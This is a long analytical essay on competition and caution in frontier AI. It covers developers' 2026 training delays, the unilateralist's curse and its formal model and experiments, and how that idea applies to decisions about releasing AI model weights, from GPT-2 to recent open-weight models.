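Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

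UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which made up for some of the lost time.

It is unclear how much all this hurt Anthropic. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so outsiders can't check the delay. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before it went public, so its revenue-generating products arrived on schedule. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

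The same blogger gives the best evidence that the delay was real. In a prospectus filed in October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A company that lies in such a document faces legal penalties. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors, which is the trade-off at the centre of the 2013 model.

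The delay is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The model predicts that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety, and Karpf observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI's pause is harder to explain this way. Even together, the pauses were small compared with the speed of the field. Shortly before the announcement, the evaluation organisation METR, using its access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic lost about as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in twelve weeks at the earlier rate, but the acceleration adds far more than that in a year.

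### Slowing down together

Armstrong and colleagues noted that teams that trust each other could agree to leave the Nash equilibrium, each taking more care because the others do. By late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask for something like this. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down, which is less than asking everyone to slow down at once.

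*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) begins with the familiar claim that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could do without its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed with the need to pace the frontier (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

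Agreement in principle did not solve the problem. In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It wanted shared standards so that more cautious developers would not fall behind. The 2013 model leaves out this uncertainty about rivals' safety choices. Its teams may not know how capable their rivals are, but in equilibrium they correctly anticipate how each rival will trade safety for speed. Real companies can't predict this, which is a good reason to have evaluators inside them.

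OpenAI also began to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and called on other companies to use it as a shared measure of progress. This makes capability more public, which could be dangerous among close rivals according to the 2013 result. Under the later race model, it would be safer unless small leads decide the race. OpenAI acted as if the later model were right, though it probably didn't think about it in those terms.

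In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In the 2013 model, safety always lowers a team's score. But if staff and customers prefer careful companies, some kinds of safety raise it, and a selfish team will adopt them.

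Amodei is the main source on how well this strategy works, and he has an interest in the answer. It also works best for practices that outsiders can see and that barely slow development. Mowshowitz (2026) further objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, so it races to stay ahead, which induces others to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. This seems hard to settle, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic.

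In his second essay, Amodei calls for legislation, including a rule that would block models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. A law would apply to every American company at once, so none would fall behind domestic rivals by complying, but it would not bind developers abroad. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

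ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about slowing down alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so much of the lead might remain. All the race models described above draw each competitor's capability independently. If laggards depend on the leader for much of their progress, a leader that slows down loses less of its lead than those models imply, at least for a while.

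### Whether talk of a race creates one

A developer who believes a rival is close behind will cut safety whether or not the rival exists. The atomic bomb is the usual example. American scientists feared a German bomb and kept working on their own even though Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was improbable, but he and his colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test. Germany was in fact far from building a bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the American one if he had known this.

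In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because the description might encourage people to start one and to neglect safety. If they are right, researchers who model AI development as a race may also help to cause one.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history of this objection, describing how American companies invoked Chinese competition to win contracts and resist regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so the article is not independent support. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales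 pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests claimed that it would let China take the lead.

According to Transformer, China's main national AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power for a single large project. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. These companies are competing with American ones despite having far less money and fewer advanced chips.

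Talk of an AI race can make agreement harder as well as make developers hurry. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which players weigh the winner's advantage against the harm from losing control. Depending on the conditions, both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. A larger advantage for the winner shrinks the range of conditions in which an agreement makes sense. So when President Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins", he is describing the situation in which cooperation is least likely, and may be helping to bring it about.

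The best reply is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete even if nobody had ever written a paper about races, because they sell similar products to the same customers and recruit from the same pool of researchers. Staying silent would also have made it harder to argue for joint restraint, since the 2026 calls to slow down rely on the same analysis. Armstrong and colleagues told their readers to reduce enmity and the number of competitors, not to help one side win.

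That reply works well for companies but less well for governments. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT appeared, some American policymakers began to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage". The phrase is Bostrom's. He had advised collaboration, but the officials who accepted his account of the advantage mostly concluded that the United States had to build AGI before China did.

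## The unilateralist's curse: the model, the remedies and the experiments

In the race models, developers take risks because each wants to win. But a group can take too many risks even when nobody in it is competing and everybody wants the same outcome. Suppose a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help other scientists prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but the most optimistic member decides for everyone by mentioning the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

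Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) used this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an FHI working paper. The idea dates from 2012 or earlier, as their colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote a mathematical addendum, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), while the paper was in preparation. Bostrom and colleagues submitted a revised version to a journal in November 2014, and it appeared in January 2016 as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

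They also give real examples. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one person doing so was enough. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's decision is harder to judge. He realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he decided that the danger of a German bomb mattered more and told his colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

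### The model

Suppose *N* people can each carry out an initiative, and its true value to everyone is *V*\*. Each person's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, independent of the other people's errors, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*.

If the initiative is harmful, *V*\* is negative, and a person wrongly acts only if their error is larger than −*V*\*. They hold back with probability *F*(−*V*\*), and all *N* people hold back with probability *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore:

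1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives these chances that a harmful initiative goes ahead:

| True value | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 37% |

As long as there is no upper limit on how wrong people can be, the chance that the initiative goes ahead approaches 100% as the group grows. The values are in units of the typical error, so the chance depends on how harmful the initiative is relative to that error. If errors were twice as large, an initiative worth −2 would go ahead as often as one worth −1 does in the table.

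Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so the average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the highest estimate becomes less accurate. The most optimistic of five people overestimates the value by about 1.2 on average, and the most optimistic of ten by about 1.5. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse.

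The problem is much smaller for good initiatives. If the true value is +1, nothing happens only if all five people are too pessimistic, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

The table is based on the assumption that errors are independent, but experts in the same field read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, ten of them would be no more likely to go ahead with the harmful initiative than one, so the chance would stay at 16%. Real groups are somewhere between these two cases, so the table probably overstates the danger for people who think alike.

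### When anyone can block

The same mathematics applies in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's consent. If it is worth +1 and each of five people can veto it, there is a 58% chance that somebody will, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays dead.

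Treaties that every signatory must ratify work this way, as does the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains many vetoes, but countries often justify them by appealing to the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying the resolution would impede peace talks.

The curse is therefore an argument against letting the most extreme opinion decide, whether it favours action or inaction. Many rules fall between letting any one member act alone and letting any one member block the rest, and a small change can help a lot. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on the moral status of AI systems, imagines ten organisations that each have a 90% chance of judging an initiative correctly. If any of them can launch a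 harmful campaign alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If a campaign needs two organisations, the chance falls to 26%, because at least two must make the mistake.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. It says that people who could carry out or block an initiative alone, and who care about the common good, should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this by talking to each other, allowing for the curse in their own reasoning, or leaving the decision to the group.

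The obvious remedy is discussion. In the example of the ten organisations, if thorough criticism reduced each one's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance that all ten would avoid the mistake would rise from about 35% to 74%. But people who could act alone don't always know who the others are, and some disagreements remain however much people discuss them. Asking many people whether to release dangerous information may also amount to releasing it.

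People who can't talk to each other can still reason about their position. An experienced bidder offers less than he thinks an item is worth, because winning would mean that everyone else thought it was worth less. Someone who could act alone should likewise ask what the initiative would be worth if nobody else were willing to do it, since that is the only case in which her decision changes anything. If several competent people have had the same opportunity and declined it, her estimate is probably too high.

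With some more assumptions, this gives an exact rule. Suppose that initiatives in general have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors have the same spread. Everyone acts only if their own estimate is above a threshold *T*. The expected result for the group is:

∫ *V* *P*(*V*) [1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)^*N*] d*V*

Here *P*(*V*) is how common initiatives of value *V* are, and the bracketed term is the chance that somebody acts on one. At the best threshold *T*, an initiative is worth zero on average, given that one person's estimate equals *T* and everyone else's is lower. This threshold is 0 for a person acting alone, 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four.

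With four people, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that any of them carries out an initiative worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance that somebody carries out one worth +1 falls only from almost 100% to 94%. They don't have to communicate, but each person needs to know roughly how many others could act and has to trust them to be equally cautious. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation, partly because the value of a real decision rarely comes as a single number. But a rough version seems feasible, in which someone who knows that several others could have acted insists on a wide margin before acting herself.

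Deferring to the group doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to somebody in particular would work to some extent, even a rule that the tallest person decides. These are the results for five people, with the same errors as before:

| Rule | Harmful initiative (−1) goes ahead | Good initiative (+1) goes ahead |
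|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone pools their evidence | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five people misjudge the initiative in the same direction, so one wild estimate can't determine the result. In effect, the group acts on the middle estimate. A vote is almost as good as pooling all the evidence, even though each person reveals only a yes or a no. People also already accept voting as a way to make decisions, unlike letting the tallest person decide.

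Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among those able to act leaves out the millions of people the initiative might affect. It also leaves out those who never acquired the means to act because they thought the initiative was a bad idea, which biases the result towards action. But outsiders may lack essential information, and in the HIV example nobody could give it to them without causing the harm in question.

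Scientists have sometimes deferred in this way. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks together. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Such agreements are difficult to reach across borders. If each country makes its own rule, the most optimistic country decides whether the work goes ahead, and the unilateralist's curse recurs between countries.

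When nobody can organise a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve. This works less well than a real vote because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. It should still restrain those who know they are unusually optimistic.

### Would rational people fall for it?

The formula assumes that people act on their own estimates without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, uses a result from a 1998 paper by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer to argue that perfectly rational people would not act this way.

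Suppose *n* scientists are deciding whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each receives a private signal that is correct with probability *p*. Publishing a bad paper is as harmful as suppressing a good one, and any one scientist can publish the paper alone.

Imagine that everyone plans to publish if their own signal is favourable, and consider one scientist whose signal is. If somebody else publishes, her decision makes no difference, so she should think only about the case in which nobody else does. Under the plan, this means that the other *n* − 1 signals were all unfavourable. Her own signal cancels one of them, which leaves *n* − 2 against publication. The probability that the paper is good is then:

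1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*n* − 2))

With signals that are 75% accurate, this probability is 25% for three scientists and less than 4% for five. She should therefore keep quiet, although her own evidence favours publishing. The plan isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if the others follow it, she does better by abandoning it.

But universal silence isn't stable either. If the others would stay silent whatever their signals were, their silence tells her nothing, and she should trust her own signal and publish. The essay describes an equilibrium in between, in which people with an unfavourable signal stay silent and people with a favourable one publish with probability *g*:

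*g* = (*k* − 1) / (*p*(*k* + 1) − 1), where *k* = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/(*n* − 1))

For 15 scientists with 75% accuracy, *k* is about 1.08 and *g* is about 15%. The chance that someone publishes a bad paper is then 43%, compared with 99% if everyone follows their signal. As the group grows, the chance settles at about 42% instead of approaching 100%.

This qualification offers little reassurance, because the same 15 scientists would also suppress a good paper 18% of the time, making them wrong in about 30% of cases overall. One scientist deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Armstrong proved in 2012 that the best strategy for identical people who can't communicate is always an equilibrium, but he noted that they might do better still if they could take different roles. Here they would do better by letting one person, chosen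 at random, decide.

Bostrom and colleagues had anticipated much of this. In a note in their working paper, they describe people who see a green light that is correct 75% of the time, and point out that these people should act on it with a probability below one, which should fall as the group grows. So the dispute is mainly about how to describe the curse. It affects people who take their own judgement at face value, and experiments can test whether most people do.

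### The experiments

*Rational Unilateralists* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms allowed impressively well for the winner's curse, a related problem. But regular bidders lose money when they get it wrong, so they have both the motive and the practice to learn, whereas hardly anyone gets to practise deciding whether to publish instructions for making a virus.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the curse directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone who could force an outcome had the same goal but different information about how to reach it.

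Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. This is the mistake the model assumes. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to do things that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often overall. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

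In one of the games, one of two boxes held a prize. The group opened box A unless at least one player insisted on box B, and each player received a private hint with a known reliability. In *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from 2025, Baldava fitted rough curves to the results, in which the players' threshold for acting on a hint was about 76% reliability when the prize was one cent and about 80% when it was a dollar. Group size made almost no difference to the players' threshold, although the best threshold rises from about 75% for three players to about 96% for forty.

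If those approximations are roughly correct, the players' level of caution happened to suit a group of three, but they failed to raise it when more people could act. That is worrying for any technology that becomes cheaper and spreads, because more people can then misuse or misjudge it while each feels no less sure than before.

These results are the best evidence that the model describes real people, including some of the professionals whose decisions matter most. But the scenarios were hypothetical and the prize was only a dollar, so fear of blame might be much stronger in a real laboratory. Fear of blame is also a crude remedy, because it discourages good initiatives along with bad ones and does little to restrain people who expect to remain anonymous.

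### Mavericks who were right

Bostrom and colleagues argue that well-meaning people who act alone are prone to error, but they admit that history often seems to show the opposite. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. In the 2013 version, the authors concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this embarrassing. The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so an imaginary vote among them would have gone against it.

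"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies to the objection that mavericks such as Daniel Ellsberg have done good by acting alone. One is that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget a larger number who failed. Another is that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public. The second reply is weak, because someone free to choose the voters can usually find a group that agrees with him.

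Bostrom and colleagues' most important reply is that the curse may have offset another bias. If past societies were far too hostile to new ideas, a tendency towards rash individual action could have brought them closer to the right balance. This is a large concession, because removing the curse would then do harm wherever the hostility remains. In the 2013 paper, they compare correcting only one of the two biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They think science has largely lost its hostility to new ideas, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

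Hornbein disagrees in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He argues that societies still punish dissent, with penalties ranging from prison to missed promotions, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. His examples of good unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. In areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, he thinks people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to its specific harms.

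Tubman and Schindler don't count against the model, because slaveholders and Nazis did not share their goals. Semmelweis is a better counterexample, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live and thought he was wrong. But a hospital that tried handwashing and found it useless could have stopped the next day. The essay on digital minds argues more generally that letting people act alone can be beneficial when the possible harm is small and easy to reverse, or when it falls mainly on the person who acts. Many celebrated mavericks fit that description, unlike someone who releases a virus.

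Hornbein's claim that altruists are a minor factor in dangerous fields also seems too confident. Lewis and colleagues cite a team that, without malicious intent, synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

But he is right that the principle could do harm if people apply it to their opinions as well as their actions. A vote is accurate because the voters make different mistakes. If they all adopt the prevailing view beforehand, a hundred votes are little more accurate than one. A commenter on Hornbein's essay suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the original slogan. This is harder than it sounds, because a community that punishes people for acting alone may also make them reluctant to disagree.

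Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas fail. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, but the rest of the world would be very unlikely to let it.

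Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated fields, and with new technologies, where such protection is missing. Leaded petrol did enormous damage because governments in the 1920s could hardly control pollution. Researchers who make flu viruses more dangerous to study them have relied on reviews by people with similar priorities, a system that was never meant for catastrophes. Rare disasters also leave little data, so experts' estimates of the danger vary widely, which in the model makes a harmful decision more likely. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would have all three features.

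## The unilateralist's curse applied to releasing and publishing AI

A developer that publishes an AI model's weights decides for everyone, like the scientist who mentions the airborne virus at a conference. The curse therefore seems to support an argument against publishing powerful models, one that relies on a mathematical model in which several people can act, nobody can undo the act, the actors' errors are independent, and they all care about the common good. These assumptions are worth checking before applying the formula to AI.

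### Checking the assumptions

The curse applies to a group of developers at about the same level. Only Google can publish the weights of a Google model, unless somebody leaks or steals them, but the danger comes from what a model can do, and several companies usually have models that can do similar things. If any of them publishes its model, everybody gets the capability. The group is larger for training methods, because researchers and students in many places can publish a good idea.

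Nobody can recall model weights that people have already copied. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model through an interface can still tighten the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. Decisions to hold back are also reversible, which makes the curse worse over time, because a developer that decides against publishing in March can reconsider in June, and a single decision to publish can't be undone.

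AI researchers move between the same companies and share many beliefs about what is dangerous, so their errors in judging a release's value overlap, whereas the basic analysis of the curse treats those errors as independent. Suppose five developers could each publish an AI model whose release would be worth −1 to the world, in units of the typical error. The middle column below shows what happens if half the variance of each developer's error comes from a mistake they all share.

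| Rule | Independent errors | Half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer may publish | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Shared beliefs therefore make a harmful release less likely when anyone may publish, but they also make a vote less reliable.

The assumption that **everyone cares about the common good** is the one that fails most clearly. Suppose publishing the same model would also bring each developer a private gain of 1. Each developer then publishes whenever its estimate of the public value is above −1, which happens half the time, and the chance that at least one of the five publishes rises from 58% to 97%. If publishing would instead bring each developer a private loss of 1, the chance falls to 11%.

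Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that some companies gain by withholding a model's weights and others by publishing them. A company that sells access to its model protects its subscriptions and usage data by keeping the weights. A rival may gain by publishing, because this attracts outside developers, can set a technical standard and makes the leader's product harder to sell, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. The company that publishes may therefore be the one with the most to gain, rather than the one that most underestimates the danger. Discussion may not stop such a company, because it might publish even if it knew exactly how harmful this would be.

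### Advice from 2017 and 2018

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether AI developers should share their work. Google, Facebook and Microsoft already published much of their research, and the recently announced OpenAI had openness in its name. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected the near-term effects to be good, because openness would let more people use software that costs almost nothing to copy.

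Bostrom's main worry was that sharing would make the race closer just before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, more teams will be close to the lead, so a leader that took six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system might lose its lead. Bostrom expected that, with enough competitors, at least one team would be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. This resembles the unilateralist's curse because the most extreme member decides for everyone, although the careless team may be selfish rather than mistaken.

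Bostrom didn't recommend general secrecy. He thought developers should share safety techniques, provided this didn't reveal too much else, and should be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. He also considered publishing freely while advanced AI was far away and stopping as it came closer. But a company that can stop sharing whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI took roughly this path within a few years, but Bostrom deserves little credit for predicting it because he only described it as an option.

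His definition of openness leaves out trained weights, which later became the most disputed thing to publish. He expected teams with the same algorithms to differ mainly in their computing power and data. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the training and so needs much less of both.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, looked at nearer-term dangers, such as automated hacking, personalised fraud, propaganda and drone attacks. The 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, and the report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technologies that already existed or could plausibly exist within five years.

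Brundage and colleagues listed several alternatives to full openness for others to investigate. Researchers in sensitive areas could assess the risks before publishing. Companies could let customers use a model without giving them its technical details. Developers could share some results only with organisations that met security and ethical standards. Brundage and colleagues also warned companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

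They expected developers and regulators to put more limits on access to powerful AI. They also doubted that limits on the spread of code would fully work on their own, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could obtain code by spying. Both forecasts could have failed but look right so far, though the second is cautious enough that it would have been hard to refute.

### GPT-2

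Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, were soon working on a real case at OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four sizes but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It withheld the others because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse.

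OpenAI then published the model in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months before the full release gave OpenAI time to study the risks at each size and other people time to adapt.

The decision to delay GPT-2's full release divided AI researchers. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that some welcomed it, while prominent critics objected, one suggesting it was either futile or a way to create hype. They trace such disputes to different beliefs about how dangerous the research is, whether holding it back works, and whether researchers need to start practising for more dangerous systems. If researchers do need the practice,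 the delay could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless.

Students soon showed that OpenAI couldn't decide alone whether a model like GPT-2 would be published. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was feasible. If publication was a mistake, this was a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because Leahy's deference to other people's judgement made little difference once the Brown group published.

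It probably wasn't much of a mistake. OpenAI monitored public forums and found only a few explicit plans for misuse, by people who seemed to lack the skill to carry them out. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues believed press coverage of the announcement had prompted them. If so, the public warning also attracted some would-be abusers. Solaiman and colleagues admitted they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

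Some of the fears had a basis. In a test at Cornell University, readers found selected fake news articles from the two largest models about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. But producing convincing text in bulk still took a lot of human supervision.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mostly affects attackers with low or moderate skill. OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and published a small version, so determined people could replicate the rest, and "security through obscurity" could no longer work. Before the announcement, OpenAI didn't know whether or how soon other laboratories would build something similar. Afterwards it largely couldn't find out how replication attempts were going, so it called for better communication between laboratories. This lack of information also matters for the curse, because a developer can't work out how cautious to be without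 knowing roughly how many others could publish.

### From GPT-3 to Kimi K3

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of GPT-3, a much larger model, in 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, which is the kind of central access that Brundage and colleagues had described. This is safer only if the provider looks for misuse and stops it. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that a convenient public interface could help unskilled people generate harmful text in bulk. Central access also let OpenAI charge for each use, so we can't tell from the decision alone whether safety or revenue mattered more.

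In February 2023, Meta tried a compromise by giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it approved, but within two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Here any recipient could act alone. If each of 1,000 recipients has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. OpenAI had written in 2019 that a model is more likely to leak if more partners have it.

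Meta published the weights of later Llama models itself. It argued that businesses wanted to adapt the models, keep their data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier. It acknowledged that wide use also benefited Meta.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, under a licence that allows almost any use. Later that year OpenAI published its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, after testing what people could do by retraining them for harmful purposes. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, opened its Kimi K3 model to customers and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run K3, so many of the people who can download it can't run it.

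These companies publish partly to win users, and the Chinese government promotes open-source AI abroad, so they don't look much like the well-meaning individuals described by the unilateralist's curse. An American company that thinks publication is dangerous can't expect its restraint to convince these companies of the danger.

### How much time holding back buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. Commey reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months in its internal 2025 evaluations. The exact figures are uncertain because the institute had only a few realistic simulated networks for its longer tests. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one large cyber test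 cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Fast replication weakens the case for holding back alone. Suppose five developers could each publish a model with some dangerous capability. Each would take two years on average, with a constant chance of publishing at any moment and no influence on the others. The first release then comes after an average of 24/5, or 4.8, months. If one developer decides never to publish, the average rises to 24/4, or six, months. That developer gives up all the benefits of publishing and delays the capability by only about five weeks on average.

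The answer changes if the other four are already holding back. The fifth developer's decision then determines whether the public gets the capability now or must wait for a developer further behind to catch up. The four-to-seven-month lag is roughly the delay that the leading closed developers achieve by all withholding their weights, and any one of them could end it by publishing its own. A company's restraint therefore achieves the most when its rivals also hold back, which is a good argument for agreeing to it jointly.

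### Whom the delay affects

A delay of a few months helps if defenders use it better than attackers do. Commey models this by dividing people into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy the behaviour of a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunists misuse a model only if it's easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software.

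The developer has four options: keep control of the model, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from published weights, but opportunists often can't or won't.

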